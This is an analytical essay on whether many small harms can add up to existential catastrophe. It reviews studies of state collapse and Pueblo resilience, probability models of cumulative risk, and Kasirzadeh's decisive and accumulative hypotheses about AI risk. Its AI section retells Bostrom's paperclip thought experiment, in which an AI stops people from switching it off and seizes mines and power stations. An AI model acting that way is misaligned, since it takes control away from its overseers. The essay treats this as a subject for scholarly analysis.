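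These examples also come from different crises. If each of the four links held half of the time, a harvest failure would weaken the response to the next shock in only one of 16 cases. Shortages can also ease. High prices encourage farmers elsewhere to plant more, and Russia lifted its ban in 2011 after less than a year. Each link is realistic, but such a chain would have to repeat faster than people could repair the damage before it threatened a whole civilisation, let alone humanity.

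### Whether states weaken with age

If harms accumulate inside a society, older states should be more likely to fall than young ones. Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University, and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) using survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death in people or failure in machines changes with age. If a state's risk of ending does not change with age, one that has lasted 200 years is as likely to end in the next decade as one that has lasted 20. An earlier study of 42 empires had found this pattern.

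Scheffer's team used a larger set of 324 premodern states, called MOROS, and checked the result against 291 polities in Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain. In both, a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. In the BBC article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, adds that the trend remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because of quarrels over succession. The team also used both early and late estimates where historians disagree about dates. The end of the Byzantine Empire, for instance, could be dated to 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, or to 1453, when the city fell to the Ottomans.

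States therefore age differently from people, whose risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's announcement of the study. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) has a misleading title, because a state that reaches 200 is no more likely to end within the next year than one that reaches 300. The levelling off might not mean that states stop ageing, because if fragile states fall early, those that reach 300 are an unusually sturdy group, and each could still be getting weaker.

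An end date in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) may mark the collapse of a whole society, but it may also mark a coup or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's change from republic to empire, which most Romans would hardly have noticed as a collapse. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge also describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Even this version would include a prosperous country annexed by a neighbour.

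Missing records could also produce the pattern. In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, Wand (2024) warns that data sets such as Seshat may include too many long-lived states, and demonstrates a statistical method to account for this. Suppose 100 states all face a constant 10% risk of ending in each decade. Ten end in the first decade, but if historians have lost track of eight of those, the records show only two endings among 92 states, or about 2%. In the second decade, nine of the remaining 90 states end, which is 10%, so the risk appears to have risen nearly fivefold.

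Kemp's criteria for inclusion may add to this bias. One requires that a state's institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma, which probably excludes some regimes that died with their founders. But the bias could explain a rise that lasts two centuries only if the record were also missing many states that survived for a hundred years or more. Some ancient kingdoms of that age may be missing, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole trend.

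Even if states do become more likely to end as they age, accumulated harm might not be the reason. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and conflict between elites, but we can't tell from states' lifespans which of them matters. A simpler explanation, which fits the pattern at least as well as accumulated harm, is that people usually found a state when they are unusually strong, perhaps after winning a war. Over several generations their advantage fades, and the state's risk of ending rises to a normal level and stays there. The researchers describe new states as having "some benefit of youth" that fades over about 200 years.

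### Warning signs in Pueblo timber

More direct evidence of declining resilience comes from the Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States. They built with timber, and tree rings can show the exact year a tree was felled. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used yearly counts of felled trees from about AD 500 to 1300 to measure building activity. Building fell sharply five times in this period, and several of these declines coincided with changes in pottery, architecture and where people lived.

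Scheffer and colleagues looked for *critical slowing down*, a pattern in which many systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Suppose a drought reduces building by 40 houses. A resilient society that makes up half of the remaining shortfall each year is five houses short after three years, while a fragile one that makes up a tenth each year is still about 29 short. As resilience declines, each year's figure therefore resembles the previous year's more closely, which statisticians can measure as autocorrelation. Fluctuations also tend to get larger.

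Autocorrelation rose before four of the five declines in building. The probability of getting results like these across all five periods by chance was 0.0038. Only two of the five periods passed the usual 5% test individually, so most of the evidence comes from taking them together. Climate does not seem to be a sufficient explanation. Bad years for maize occurred throughout these centuries, often without any collapse, and some were worse than those just before a transformation. Archaeologists have also found signs of increasing violence towards the end of three of the periods and, in some cases, signs of increasing inequality.

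The building record shows no clear warning, however, before the largest event, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region during a severe drought in the late 1200s. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes, including the climate and pressure from other groups. In this record, accumulated weakness preceded the smaller transformations, but the largest may have needed a strong external shock.

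Scheffer and colleagues think people were losing faith in their way of life, but felled trees are only an indirect measure of this. They also analysed only periods that ended in a decline, so the study cannot show how often the same warning signs appear without one. Still, the Pueblo study is better evidence for stresses and triggers than the lifespans of states are, because it measures slower recovery before the decline. Kemp's BBC article reports similar signs among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe, whose populations took longer to recover from shocks just before they collapsed.

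### Populations that learned from disaster

A study of much older populations found that frequent disturbances made them more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of harms simply accumulating. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Most of that period has no written records, so the researchers used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in population. A period with many dated hearths, bones and tools probably had more people than one with few. The researchers counted a downturn whenever this measure fell significantly below the growth they expected.

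They calculated two scores for each downturn:

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is the level at the start of the downturn, x is the lowest level and e is the level at the end. If a population measure starts at 100, falls to 60 and recovers to 90 by the end of the downturn, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. A resistance of 1 would mean no fall, and a resilience of 1 would mean a full recovery.

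Populations that went through downturns more often tended to lose less in each one (resistance) and to recover more of the loss (resilience). Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in resilience. If each shock simply left a population weaker, later downturns should have been deeper. Farming and herding peoples went through downturns more often than most others. Riris and colleagues speculate that people who lived through a downturn learned more about their land, built stronger ties with other communities and passed this knowledge on.

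However, part of this result may come from how Riris and colleagues measured frequency. They describe dividing a downturn's position in its region's sequence by its duration. The fourth downturn in a region would score 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 20 if it lasted 200. Short downturns therefore score higher on frequency, and they also give a population less time to shrink, so some of the link between frequency and resistance would appear even if nobody had learned anything.

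Regions with many downturns are also bound to be places where people coped, because a population has to survive its first downturn to have a second. Riris and colleagues left out regions with no downturns. Radiocarbon dates also don't show whether a government fell or a language died out. The study is good evidence that repeated shocks do not inevitably wear a population down, but weaker evidence that shocks make people stronger.

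The results on Pueblo building and on prehistoric populations can both be right. A political order may become more fragile while the people under it become better at surviving its end. For example, villagers might learn to store their own grain because they no longer trust the ruler's granaries. The effect of a shock probably also depends on how much time and surplus people have afterwards. Half of the prehistoric downturns lasted 98 years or more, which gave several generations a chance to adapt. People who face a pandemic, a war and a food crisis within one decade may not have time to adapt.

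### Past collapses and one connected world

*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) draws on more than 440 state lifespans over 5,000 years to explain why large, hierarchical societies keep collapsing. Kemp argued on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that societies become unstable once inequality and hierarchy reach a high level. According to the publisher's summary, he also thinks more democratic societies tend to be more resilient. This is a plausible account of a stress that builds up over generations, but the lifespans alone cannot confirm it because they record when states ended, not why.

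Kemp also doubts that past collapses were as terrible as people assume. In an interview, *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, he points out that people became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. By one estimate in his BBC article, inequality in the late western empire had reached three-quarters of its theoretical maximum, so most of its subjects had little to lose. *The people’s history of collapse*, a review of the book, notes that most accounts of collapse come from the rich and powerful, who lost the most. Some collapses were severe, though. After Mycenaean Greece fell, people lost the use of writing and the population declined.

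Populations usually recovered from past downturns, though often not fully. In the data that Riris and colleagues collected, 86% of downturns ended with the population measure still below its starting level, and another downturn often began before it got back to that level. The median resilience score was 0.64, so the measure had typically regained nearly four-fifths of its loss by the end of a downturn. Over the longer term, the human population kept growing.

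All of these collapses were regional, however. No worldwide society has ever collapsed, so the historical record cannot provide a rate for such an event. Kemp acknowledges in his BBC article that it is unclear whether today's world follows the patterns he and his colleagues found in individual states. Even if a typical state becomes fragile after two centuries, that would give little reason to expect a global collapse 200 years after globalisation began.

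The mechanisms may carry over better than the rates. Governments still face distrust, and inequality still creates resentment. But societies are more connected now, which changes what happens after a failure. Few ancient farmers could count on imported grain after a bad harvest, whereas countries that could not develop a COVID-19 vaccine could import one. The same connections had also spread the virus around the world within weeks. Connection is probably a large net benefit for small and medium shocks. But past societies had an advantage in shocks that disable the connections themselves, because they depended on them less.

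Kemp gives two further reasons why a global collapse would be worse than past ones. Rulers who try to hold on to power now have nuclear weapons, whereas earlier rulers had swords or muskets. And people in the past relied less on states for services, so they could return to farming or foraging fairly easily, but most people today have never grown their own food. These are good reasons to expect more deaths, but they don't show that the survivors could not rebuild, and today's subsistence farmers would already have the skills they needed.

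Survivors in the historical cases also depended on outside help that a worldwide collapse would remove. The Pueblo farmers who abandoned the Four Corners in the late 1200s moved south and south-east, where other communities were building a new way of life. If crops failed and governments fell everywhere at once, refugees would have no such place to go.

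## Formal models of cumulative existential risk

Past collapses do not provide a rate for worldwide collapse, so quantifying the danger requires a model. Most published models are simple enough to work through by hand. They treat accumulation quite differently, and some omit it.

### Cumulative probability and cumulative harm

If an existential catastrophe has the same chance p of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

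1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of existential catastrophe is 0.1% each year, the cumulative chance is 9.5% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. The cumulative chance grows even though the yearly chance stays the same.

Harm accumulates only if p itself rises because of earlier damage. The formula then needs a separate probability for each year:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

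If the yearly chance of existential catastrophe starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year, it reaches 0.7% by the end of a century. The total chance over the century is then 27%, compared with 9.5% if the yearly chance had stayed at 0.1%.

Ord uses the term *existential security* for "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The forum post *what is existential security* explains that even a very low yearly risk, if it stays constant, makes catastrophe practically certain over a long enough time. To keep the total risk low, people would have to keep reducing the yearly risk. If the risk were 1 in 6 this century and halved in every century after that, the total risk over all future time would be about 30%.

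Estimates of p can also change when the danger itself has not. Ord gives an example of each kind of change in *The Precipice Revisited*. Action on climate change made the world safer by reducing emissions below what they would have been. Climate scientists also narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming look less likely, although the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed. Estimates could also get steadily worse only because researchers were learning more, so a run of worsening estimates is weak evidence that harm is accumulating.

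Putting an average value of p into the formula when p is uncertain can also overstate the cumulative risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or zero. The average is 0.5%, which gives a 99% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. The correct answer is 50%, because there is an even chance that the danger does not exist.

Some models let risk vary over time. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán adds more realistic patterns of risk, and efforts to reduce it whose effects last for varying lengths of time, to an earlier model by Ord, David Thorstad and Thomas Adamczewski. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity could expect to survive only five more full centuries on average, but if the danger soon passed, it could survive for millions of years. Such a model takes the pattern of risk as an input, so explaining why the risk rises or falls requires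 looking at the conditions behind it.

### Ord's risk factors

An existential risk factor, in Ord's sense, is a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) summarises it. To measure one, Ord imagines a button that would eliminate it. If X is an existential catastrophe this century and f is the level of great-power tension, then

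contribution of f = P(X with f as it is) − P(X with f at its minimum)

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so such a war contributes about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%, so on these figures reducing tension between China and the United States could do more for humanity's survival than tracking asteroids.

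The button in this thought experiment must change only the level of tension. Peaceful periods may also have had richer governments and better diplomats, so a historian who compared them with warlike periods would credit peace with some of the effects of money and diplomacy. Nobody can run the experiment, and Ord's estimate of one tenth is a judgement.

His figure also compares only two levels of tension, so it does not show how risk changes between them. Whether small increases in tension add up to serious danger depends on that relationship. If risk rises steadily with tension, every treaty helps by about the same amount. If nearly all of the increase comes at the highest levels, a treaty signed in a calm decade achieves little, while one signed during a crisis might achieve a great deal. The level of tension also changes over time. In *The Precipice*, Ord thought it "almost unthinkable"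 that great powers would fight each other this decade. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he concluded that the nuclear powers had come substantially closer to nuclear war, though he did not give a new estimate.

Contributions measured this way need not add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. Suppose 6 percentage points of risk come from scenarios that require both a war and a breakdown of the food trade. Eliminating either one removes all 6 points, so their contributions add up to 12. If instead both conditions were already present and either was enough to cause the disaster, eliminating only one would not reduce the risk, so each would have a contribution of zero.

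Ord doubts that combinations of disasters add much to existential risk. If two independent catastrophes each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, adds that people may be too easily convinced by stories in which several things go wrong, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable.

The arithmetic is right for two rare, independent catastrophes, but lesser harms are more common and more numerous. If twenty independent kinds of harm each have a 10% chance of happening in a century, there is a 61% chance that at least two will happen. Independence is also doubtful. If the first of Ord's two catastrophes raised the chance of the second to 1 in 4, the chance of both would be 1 in 400, 25 times as high. Ord accepts that correlations could change the answer, and says that hardly anyone has tried to construct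 the most worrying cases. He notes that researchers at CSER think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects.

The importance of a risk factor depends mainly on the size of the risks it makes worse. Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If extreme climate change had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would make that risk ten times as high, it would add 0.0045 percentage points. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. If ordinary climate change strained governments enough to raise that risk by a tenth, it would add a full percentage point, more than 200 times as much. Ord's actual guess for climate change as a risk factor is between 0.1% and 1%. A mild but widespread strain could therefore matter more than a dramatic combination of disasters, if it weakens the response to the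 largest threats.

### Three layers of defence

A risk factor shows up in Ord's measure only as a change in the total. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe where the change would happen. To cause extinction, a danger has to get past prevention, then response, then resilience:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000.

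Halving c, g or e halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing relative changes. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, cutting c by five percentage points halves the risk, while the same cut to g reduces it by a quarter and the same cut to e eliminates it. For a large asteroid, g is close to one because the damage is worldwide before anyone can respond.

Because the probabilities are multiplied, a condition that weakens every layer raises the risk more than its effect on any one layer would suggest. If distrust between governments doubled c, g and e, the chance of extinction would rise eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give regional wars as an example of such a condition, since they can hinder cooperation against many dangers without threatening humanity directly. Specialisation and global interdependence may also weaken resilience gradually,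 without any conspicuous event.

One disaster can disable the defences against another. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at a different airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion prevented pilots from keeping to separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Neither the attack nor ordinary traffic alone would have caused the collision.

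Both g and e are conditional probabilities, which people can easily forget when they estimate each layer separately. Suppose the world's governments are equally likely to work well or badly this century. If they work well, each of the three layers fails 10% of the time, and the chance of extinction is 0.1%. If they work badly, each layer fails 50% of the time, and the chance is 12.5%. The overall chance of extinction is therefore 6.3%. Multiplying the layers' average failure rates of 30% gives only 2.7%, which understates the risk by more than half because it treats the layers as independent when they tend to fail together.

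Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers and between risks. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research into a cure. Risks are also hard to separate. In one of their scenarios, a conventional war becomes nuclear, civilisation never recovers, and centuries later the survivors die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. The later disaster has to be included in e for the nuclear war, but it may also have its own entry on a list of threats, so adding up the entries could count the same extinction twice.

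The model also covers only extinction, and it does not track change over time, because one set of values for c, g and e describes a whole period. It can show that weaker defences make extinction more likely, but not how one disaster weakens defences against the next.

### Outcomes with and without a catastrophe

Extinction is not the only existentially adverse outcome, and some of the others might not involve a catastrophe at all. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this by adding a term to the product of catastrophe and non-recovery:

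P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any existentially adverse outcome, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is again the chance of avoiding every such outcome if C happens. The added term, P(E without C), covers cases such as a gradual, permanent loss of human influence over the future. If P(C) is 10%, Q is 95% and P(E without C) is 0.5%, the total probability of E is 1%, and preventing every catastrophe would only halve it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that omitting the added term amounts to assuming it is zero.

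The two terms do not correspond to decisive and accumulative pathways. Decades of lesser harms could end in a worldwide collapse, which would count as a catastrophe even though no single event caused it. The same decline without a recognisable collapse would belong to the added term. The boundary depends on what counts as C, and moving it shifts probability from one term to the other without changing the total.

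Q can be misleading by itself because it can fall even when existential risk falls. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a mild catastrophe, which humanity would survive with its prospects intact 99% of the time, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which it would survive that way 50% of the time. Q is then 94%, and the existential risk from catastrophes is 0.59%. If governments prevented two-thirds of the mild catastrophes, the risk would fall to 0.53%, but Q would also fall, to 87%, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes would be severe.

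Separate values of Q for different outcomes are also difficult to combine. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, a 90% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 90% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Its chance of avoiding all three could be from 79%, if the bad outcomes never overlap, to 90%, if they overlap as much as possible. Multiplying the figures gives about 80%, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent.

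The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds however the world works, and for the same reason it predicts nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki supply no numbers for it. They do offer a separate, uncalibrated score for how dangerous conditions might interact:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The logistic function gives a score of 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where e is about 2.718 and u is a baseline plus an amount for each condition and a further amount for each pair that occurs together. With an invented baseline of −6, the score is 0.002. One condition that adds 2 to u raises the score to 0.018. Two such conditions raise it to 0.12, an increase more than three times the sum of their separate effects. If the pair adds another 3, the score is 0.73. Even without that added amount, the curve can make harms seem to reinforce one another. Anyone who used it to argue that harms combine would need evidence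 for the curve, and nobody has that evidence.

### A simulation of collapse and recovery

A model has to follow a society from year to year to represent accumulation properly. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten imagined futures for civilisation over 1,000 years, running each one 200 times. They wanted to know how much of the time a civilisation would be technologically active, partly to help explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

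Each simulated civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses if the stock runs out or a random shock strikes. A collapsed civilisation loses part of its technology and lies dormant for a fixed period, which ranges from 20 to 100 years across the scenarios where collapse is possible. It then regains a set share of its original stock and starts again.

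| Scenario | How long the first stock would last without shocks | Yearly chance of a shock | Share of stock restored | Collapses in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | For ever | 0 | Not needed | None |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 years | 0.05% | 80% | None in about two-thirds of runs |
| Ouroboros | 615 years | 0 | 35% | About 2 |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 years | 0.5% | 25% | About 4.5 |
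| Living with the Land | 240 years | 0 | 10% | About 6.6 |
| Big Brother is Watching | 333 years | 0.3% | 15% | Nearly 10 |

In Transhumanism, the probability of collapse accumulates over time, but harm does not. Its resources would outlast the simulation many times over, so only a shock can cause a collapse, and the chance of a shock is constant. The formula for constant risk gives a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years, close to the share of runs that did. Living with the Land has no shocks and collapses because its consumption adds up. The stock lasts 240 years at first, but only 24 years after each collapse, followed by another century of dormancy. The average run was active for 38% of the time, but the share after the first collapse is only about 19%.

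Blanco and colleagues varied four of their settings one at a time. The share of resources restored after a collapse and the rate at which the civilisation used them up generally made the most difference, except in Sword of Damocles, a high-technology society in which the chance of a shock mattered most. These rankings depend partly on how far they moved each setting. They varied the rate of use 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5 units a year, and the yearly chance of a shock from zero to 0.5%. A wider range for the chance of a shock would have made it look more important.

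They also found sharp thresholds. In Ouroboros, a future of repeated collapse and regrowth, restoring up to 15% of the stock led to three collapses, 20 to 50% led to two, and 60% led to one. They suggest that modest investments near such thresholds could have disproportionate benefits. But these particular thresholds come from the length of the simulation. The first collapse is in about year 615, and the dormancy ends in year 685. If the civilisation gets back half of its stock, it runs out again in about year 993, just before the simulation ends. With 60%, it would run out in about year 1054, after the simulation ends, so the second collapse isn't counted.

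A longer simulation would move these thresholds but not remove the collapses, because nothing renews the stock while a civilisation is active, so any civilisation in the model that uses resources will eventually run out. Golden Age lasts because Blanco and colleagues set both its resource use and its chance of a shock to zero. They conclude that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design", but they chose the designs, including how well each form of government would cope with a collapse. They acknowledge that these values are assumptions, not observations. Random variation between runs was only about 5% for most settings, so the spread of the results greatly understates the uncertainty.

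Harm accumulates less in the model than the repeated collapses suggest. A tenth collapse damages resources no more than the second, and earlier collapses do not change the chance of a shock. Technology affects neither resources nor shocks, so how much of it survives a collapse hardly changes the results. Blanco and colleagues call the random shocks "existential hazards", but every civilisation in the model recovers on schedule, so none of the collapses is an existentially adverse outcome.

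A small change to Ouroboros would make such an outcome possible. Suppose each recovery after the first restored only 80% as much as the one before, because people had already used the most accessible ores and fuels. The active periods would last 615 years, then 215, 172, 138 and so on. Civilisation would fade away even though no single collapse was final, because its active periods would total less than 1,700 years however many times it recovered.

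### A society that loses resilience

An even simpler model isolates the effect that the simulation leaves out. Suppose one shock strikes the world each year, with a random size that averages 1, and society collapses if the shock is larger than its resilience, R. If the sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which large shocks quickly become very rare, the yearly chance of collapse is

P(collapse) = e^(−R)

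The yearly chance of collapse is about 1 in 22,000 when R is 10 and about 1 in 148 when R is 5. Halving resilience therefore raises the yearly chance about 148-fold and the chance of collapse within a century from about 0.5% to 49%, even though the shocks are no larger or more frequent.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. If the yearly chance of a shock larger than R is instead 1/R², very large shocks are much more common, and halving R from 10 to 5 raises that chance only fourfold, from 1% to 4%. When this second distribution is scaled to give the same starting risk as the first, halving resilience raises the risk over a century from 0.5% to only 1.8%, instead of 49%. The claim that eroding resilience is very dangerous therefore depends on an assumption about how rare large shocks are. War deaths seem to follow a distribution more like the second, in which the largest wars account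 for much of the total.

Resilience would probably decline gradually. If R fell steadily from 10 to 5 over a century of exponential shocks, the chance of collapse in that century would be about 1 in 8. Nearly two-thirds of that risk would come in the last twenty years. After the first fifty years, resilience would have fallen by a quarter, but there would be a 99% chance that no collapse had happened, so people looking back would have little reason to think anything was wrong.

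The model so far does not explain why resilience declines. Suppose each shock larger than 3, which would come about once every 20 years, reduces society's resilience by half a unit. The average loss is 0.025 units a year. If people can repair 0.03 units a year, resilience stays near its starting level and the harms do not build up. If they can repair only 0.01, resilience falls from 10 to 5 in about 330 years. The shocks are identical in both cases, so identifying the declining society would require a record of repairs as well as disasters.

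Existential risk is the chance of collapse multiplied by the chance of non-recovery. If the chance of non-recovery is 1%, halving resilience raises existential risk over a century from about 0.005% to 0.5%. The harms that weaken a society may also make recovery harder. If they also raised the chance of non-recovery to 5%, existential risk would be about 2.5%, more than 500 times the original figure. But if the chance of non-recovery were one in a million, even a 49% chance of collapse would add almost no existential risk.

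### Missing measurements

Resilience has no agreed unit, so nobody can put a number on the world's resilience today. Signs of slower recovery, like those Scheffer and colleagues looked for in Pueblo construction, are probably the best substitute, and researchers could track them in food prices, power supplies and hospitals. But a country that recovers quickly from floods may be helpless against an epidemic, so a single number could hide a serious weakness.

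The record of past shocks is also too short to show how rare the largest ones are. In the exponential example, the largest shock in a typical century is about size 5. A hundred years of perfect records would then contain no direct evidence about shocks of size 10, and several distributions that fit the records equally well could give very different probabilities for shocks of that size.

Data on how harms depend on one another are even scarcer. If two disasters each have a 1% chance of happening in any year and are independent, they will coincide about once in 10,000 years. If one makes the other ten times as likely, they will coincide about once in 1,000 years. A century of records would most likely contain no coincidence in either case. Researchers can learn more by studying the links directly, for example by measuring how often a failed harvest leads governments to ban exports.

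No one can check a forecast of existential catastrophe against past cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability of such a catastrophe from AI, and that existing estimates rest on theory and personal judgement. Most estimates of existential risk as a whole have the same basis. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) summarise a survey of the methods in use and report that none is perfect, and that researchers need to apply them more rigorously and openly so that others can examine their limits. Blanco and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can change an assumption and see how the results change.

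Researchers could still test parts of these models. A model of food shocks should reproduce the rice crisis of 2007–2008 when given the harvests and export bans of those years. A model of collapse and recovery, fitted to half of the societies in a historical databank, should predict roughly how long the other half took to recover. A model that failed such tests would deserve little trust as a guide to global collapse, but passing them would be only modest evidence in its favor, because every collapse in the databank was regional.

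## The accumulative pathway in the case of artificial intelligence

Scholars have debated decisive and accumulative pathways most fully for artificial intelligence. AI is also a useful test case because so many people already use it that researchers can check whether some of the harms that are supposed to accumulate are happening.

### Two hypotheses about AI

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out two hypotheses in her 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI (one that surpasses people at nearly every mental task) causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. This matches Ord's picture of a single decisive moment. The usual illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any ill will toward humanity, the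 AI stops people from switching it off, because it could make no more paperclips if they did, and takes over mines, factories and power stations to make more. The argument relies on the claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference.

Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-related harms gradually wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Researchers already study most of these harms, such as disinformation, discrimination and loss of privacy, but seldom describe them as threats to humanity. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries were different from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the harms that concern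 Gebru could be an early stage of a danger as large as the one that worries Hinton.

| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of disturbance | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems, each causing local harm |
| Spread | Quickly reaches nearly every important system | Moves through particular clusters of connected systems |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction, with nothing to counteract it | Builds up slowly, with partial recoveries, until a trigger causes collapse |

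These three differences need not go together. One AI could weaken a society slowly, and thousands of simple trading programs could cause a crash within minutes. Partly for this reason, writers distinguish decisive from accumulative risks in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classes a rapid cascade as decisive even if the underlying weakness built up beforehand, and reserves "accumulative" for a gradual loss of human influence. Kasirzadeh's main scenario would be decisive by that standard, but she counts it as accumulative because the earlier harms make the final trigger so destructive.

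### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the threats it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it to that person's reactions. Fakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible, and people cannot be sure that a message from a friend is genuine. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and hijacked devices form networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves even when nobody is looking. AI systems also profile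 people in opaque ways, which routinely leads to unfair treatment.

The economy is also doing badly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. American and Chinese blocs have separate technologies and financial systems, and AI trading programs make markets more volatile.

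Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

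Much of this sequence is plausible, but the trigger is major. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, yet a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster for any society. To judge how much the accumulated harms contributed, one would have to imagine the same attack without them. Accumulation explains most of the damage if a healthy society would have lost power for two weeks and the weakened one for two years, but almost none if both would have lost it for two years.

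The collapse is supposed to become unrecoverable only at the end, after the wars begin. Kasirzadeh writes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that "the potential for irreversible collapse is a stark reality". She does not explain what would prevent the survivors, or their descendants, from rebuilding. A blackout does not use up fuel or kill the engineers who could repair the grid. A large nuclear war might darken the sky, but she does not mention one, and Rodriguez thought humanity would very probably survive even that. The engineered pathogens could be more dangerous, but they play no part in the final sequence of events. Mass surveillance could help a regime rule permanently, but in this scenario governments are losing control.

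The scenario therefore supports the claim that AI-related harms could make a global disaster much worse, but not the claim that the damage would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in such a pathway, including the spread of the damage, needs its own evidence. They and Kasirzadeh cite a 2010 study in which Buldyrev and colleagues modelled how failures in one network can bring down another that depends on it. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that applying this result to real infrastructure requires evidence about actual connections and safeguards.

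### Past collapses and the problem of complexity

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. That is a good answer to anyone who expects a collapse to stay local. But the objection is also about recovery, and COVID-19 is a poor example of failure to recover because most of the disruption was temporary. She could have argued instead that survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help, which would make recovery slower and less likely, though not impossible.

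Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to use, since tracking the combined effects of many small disruptions may be impractical. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because real harms interact and the paperclip story leaves out most of the ways in which AI affects society. She adds that researchers could watch for warning signs that a system was nearing a critical threshold. However, the model may still not be usable, even if it is more realistic. Kasirzadeh does not say where any threshold lies, and she acknowledges that nobody yet knows how the feedback loops interact. Until someone builds and tests the simulations she calls for, almost any run of bad news would fit the hypothesis, and so would a run of good news, because she allows for temporary recoveries.

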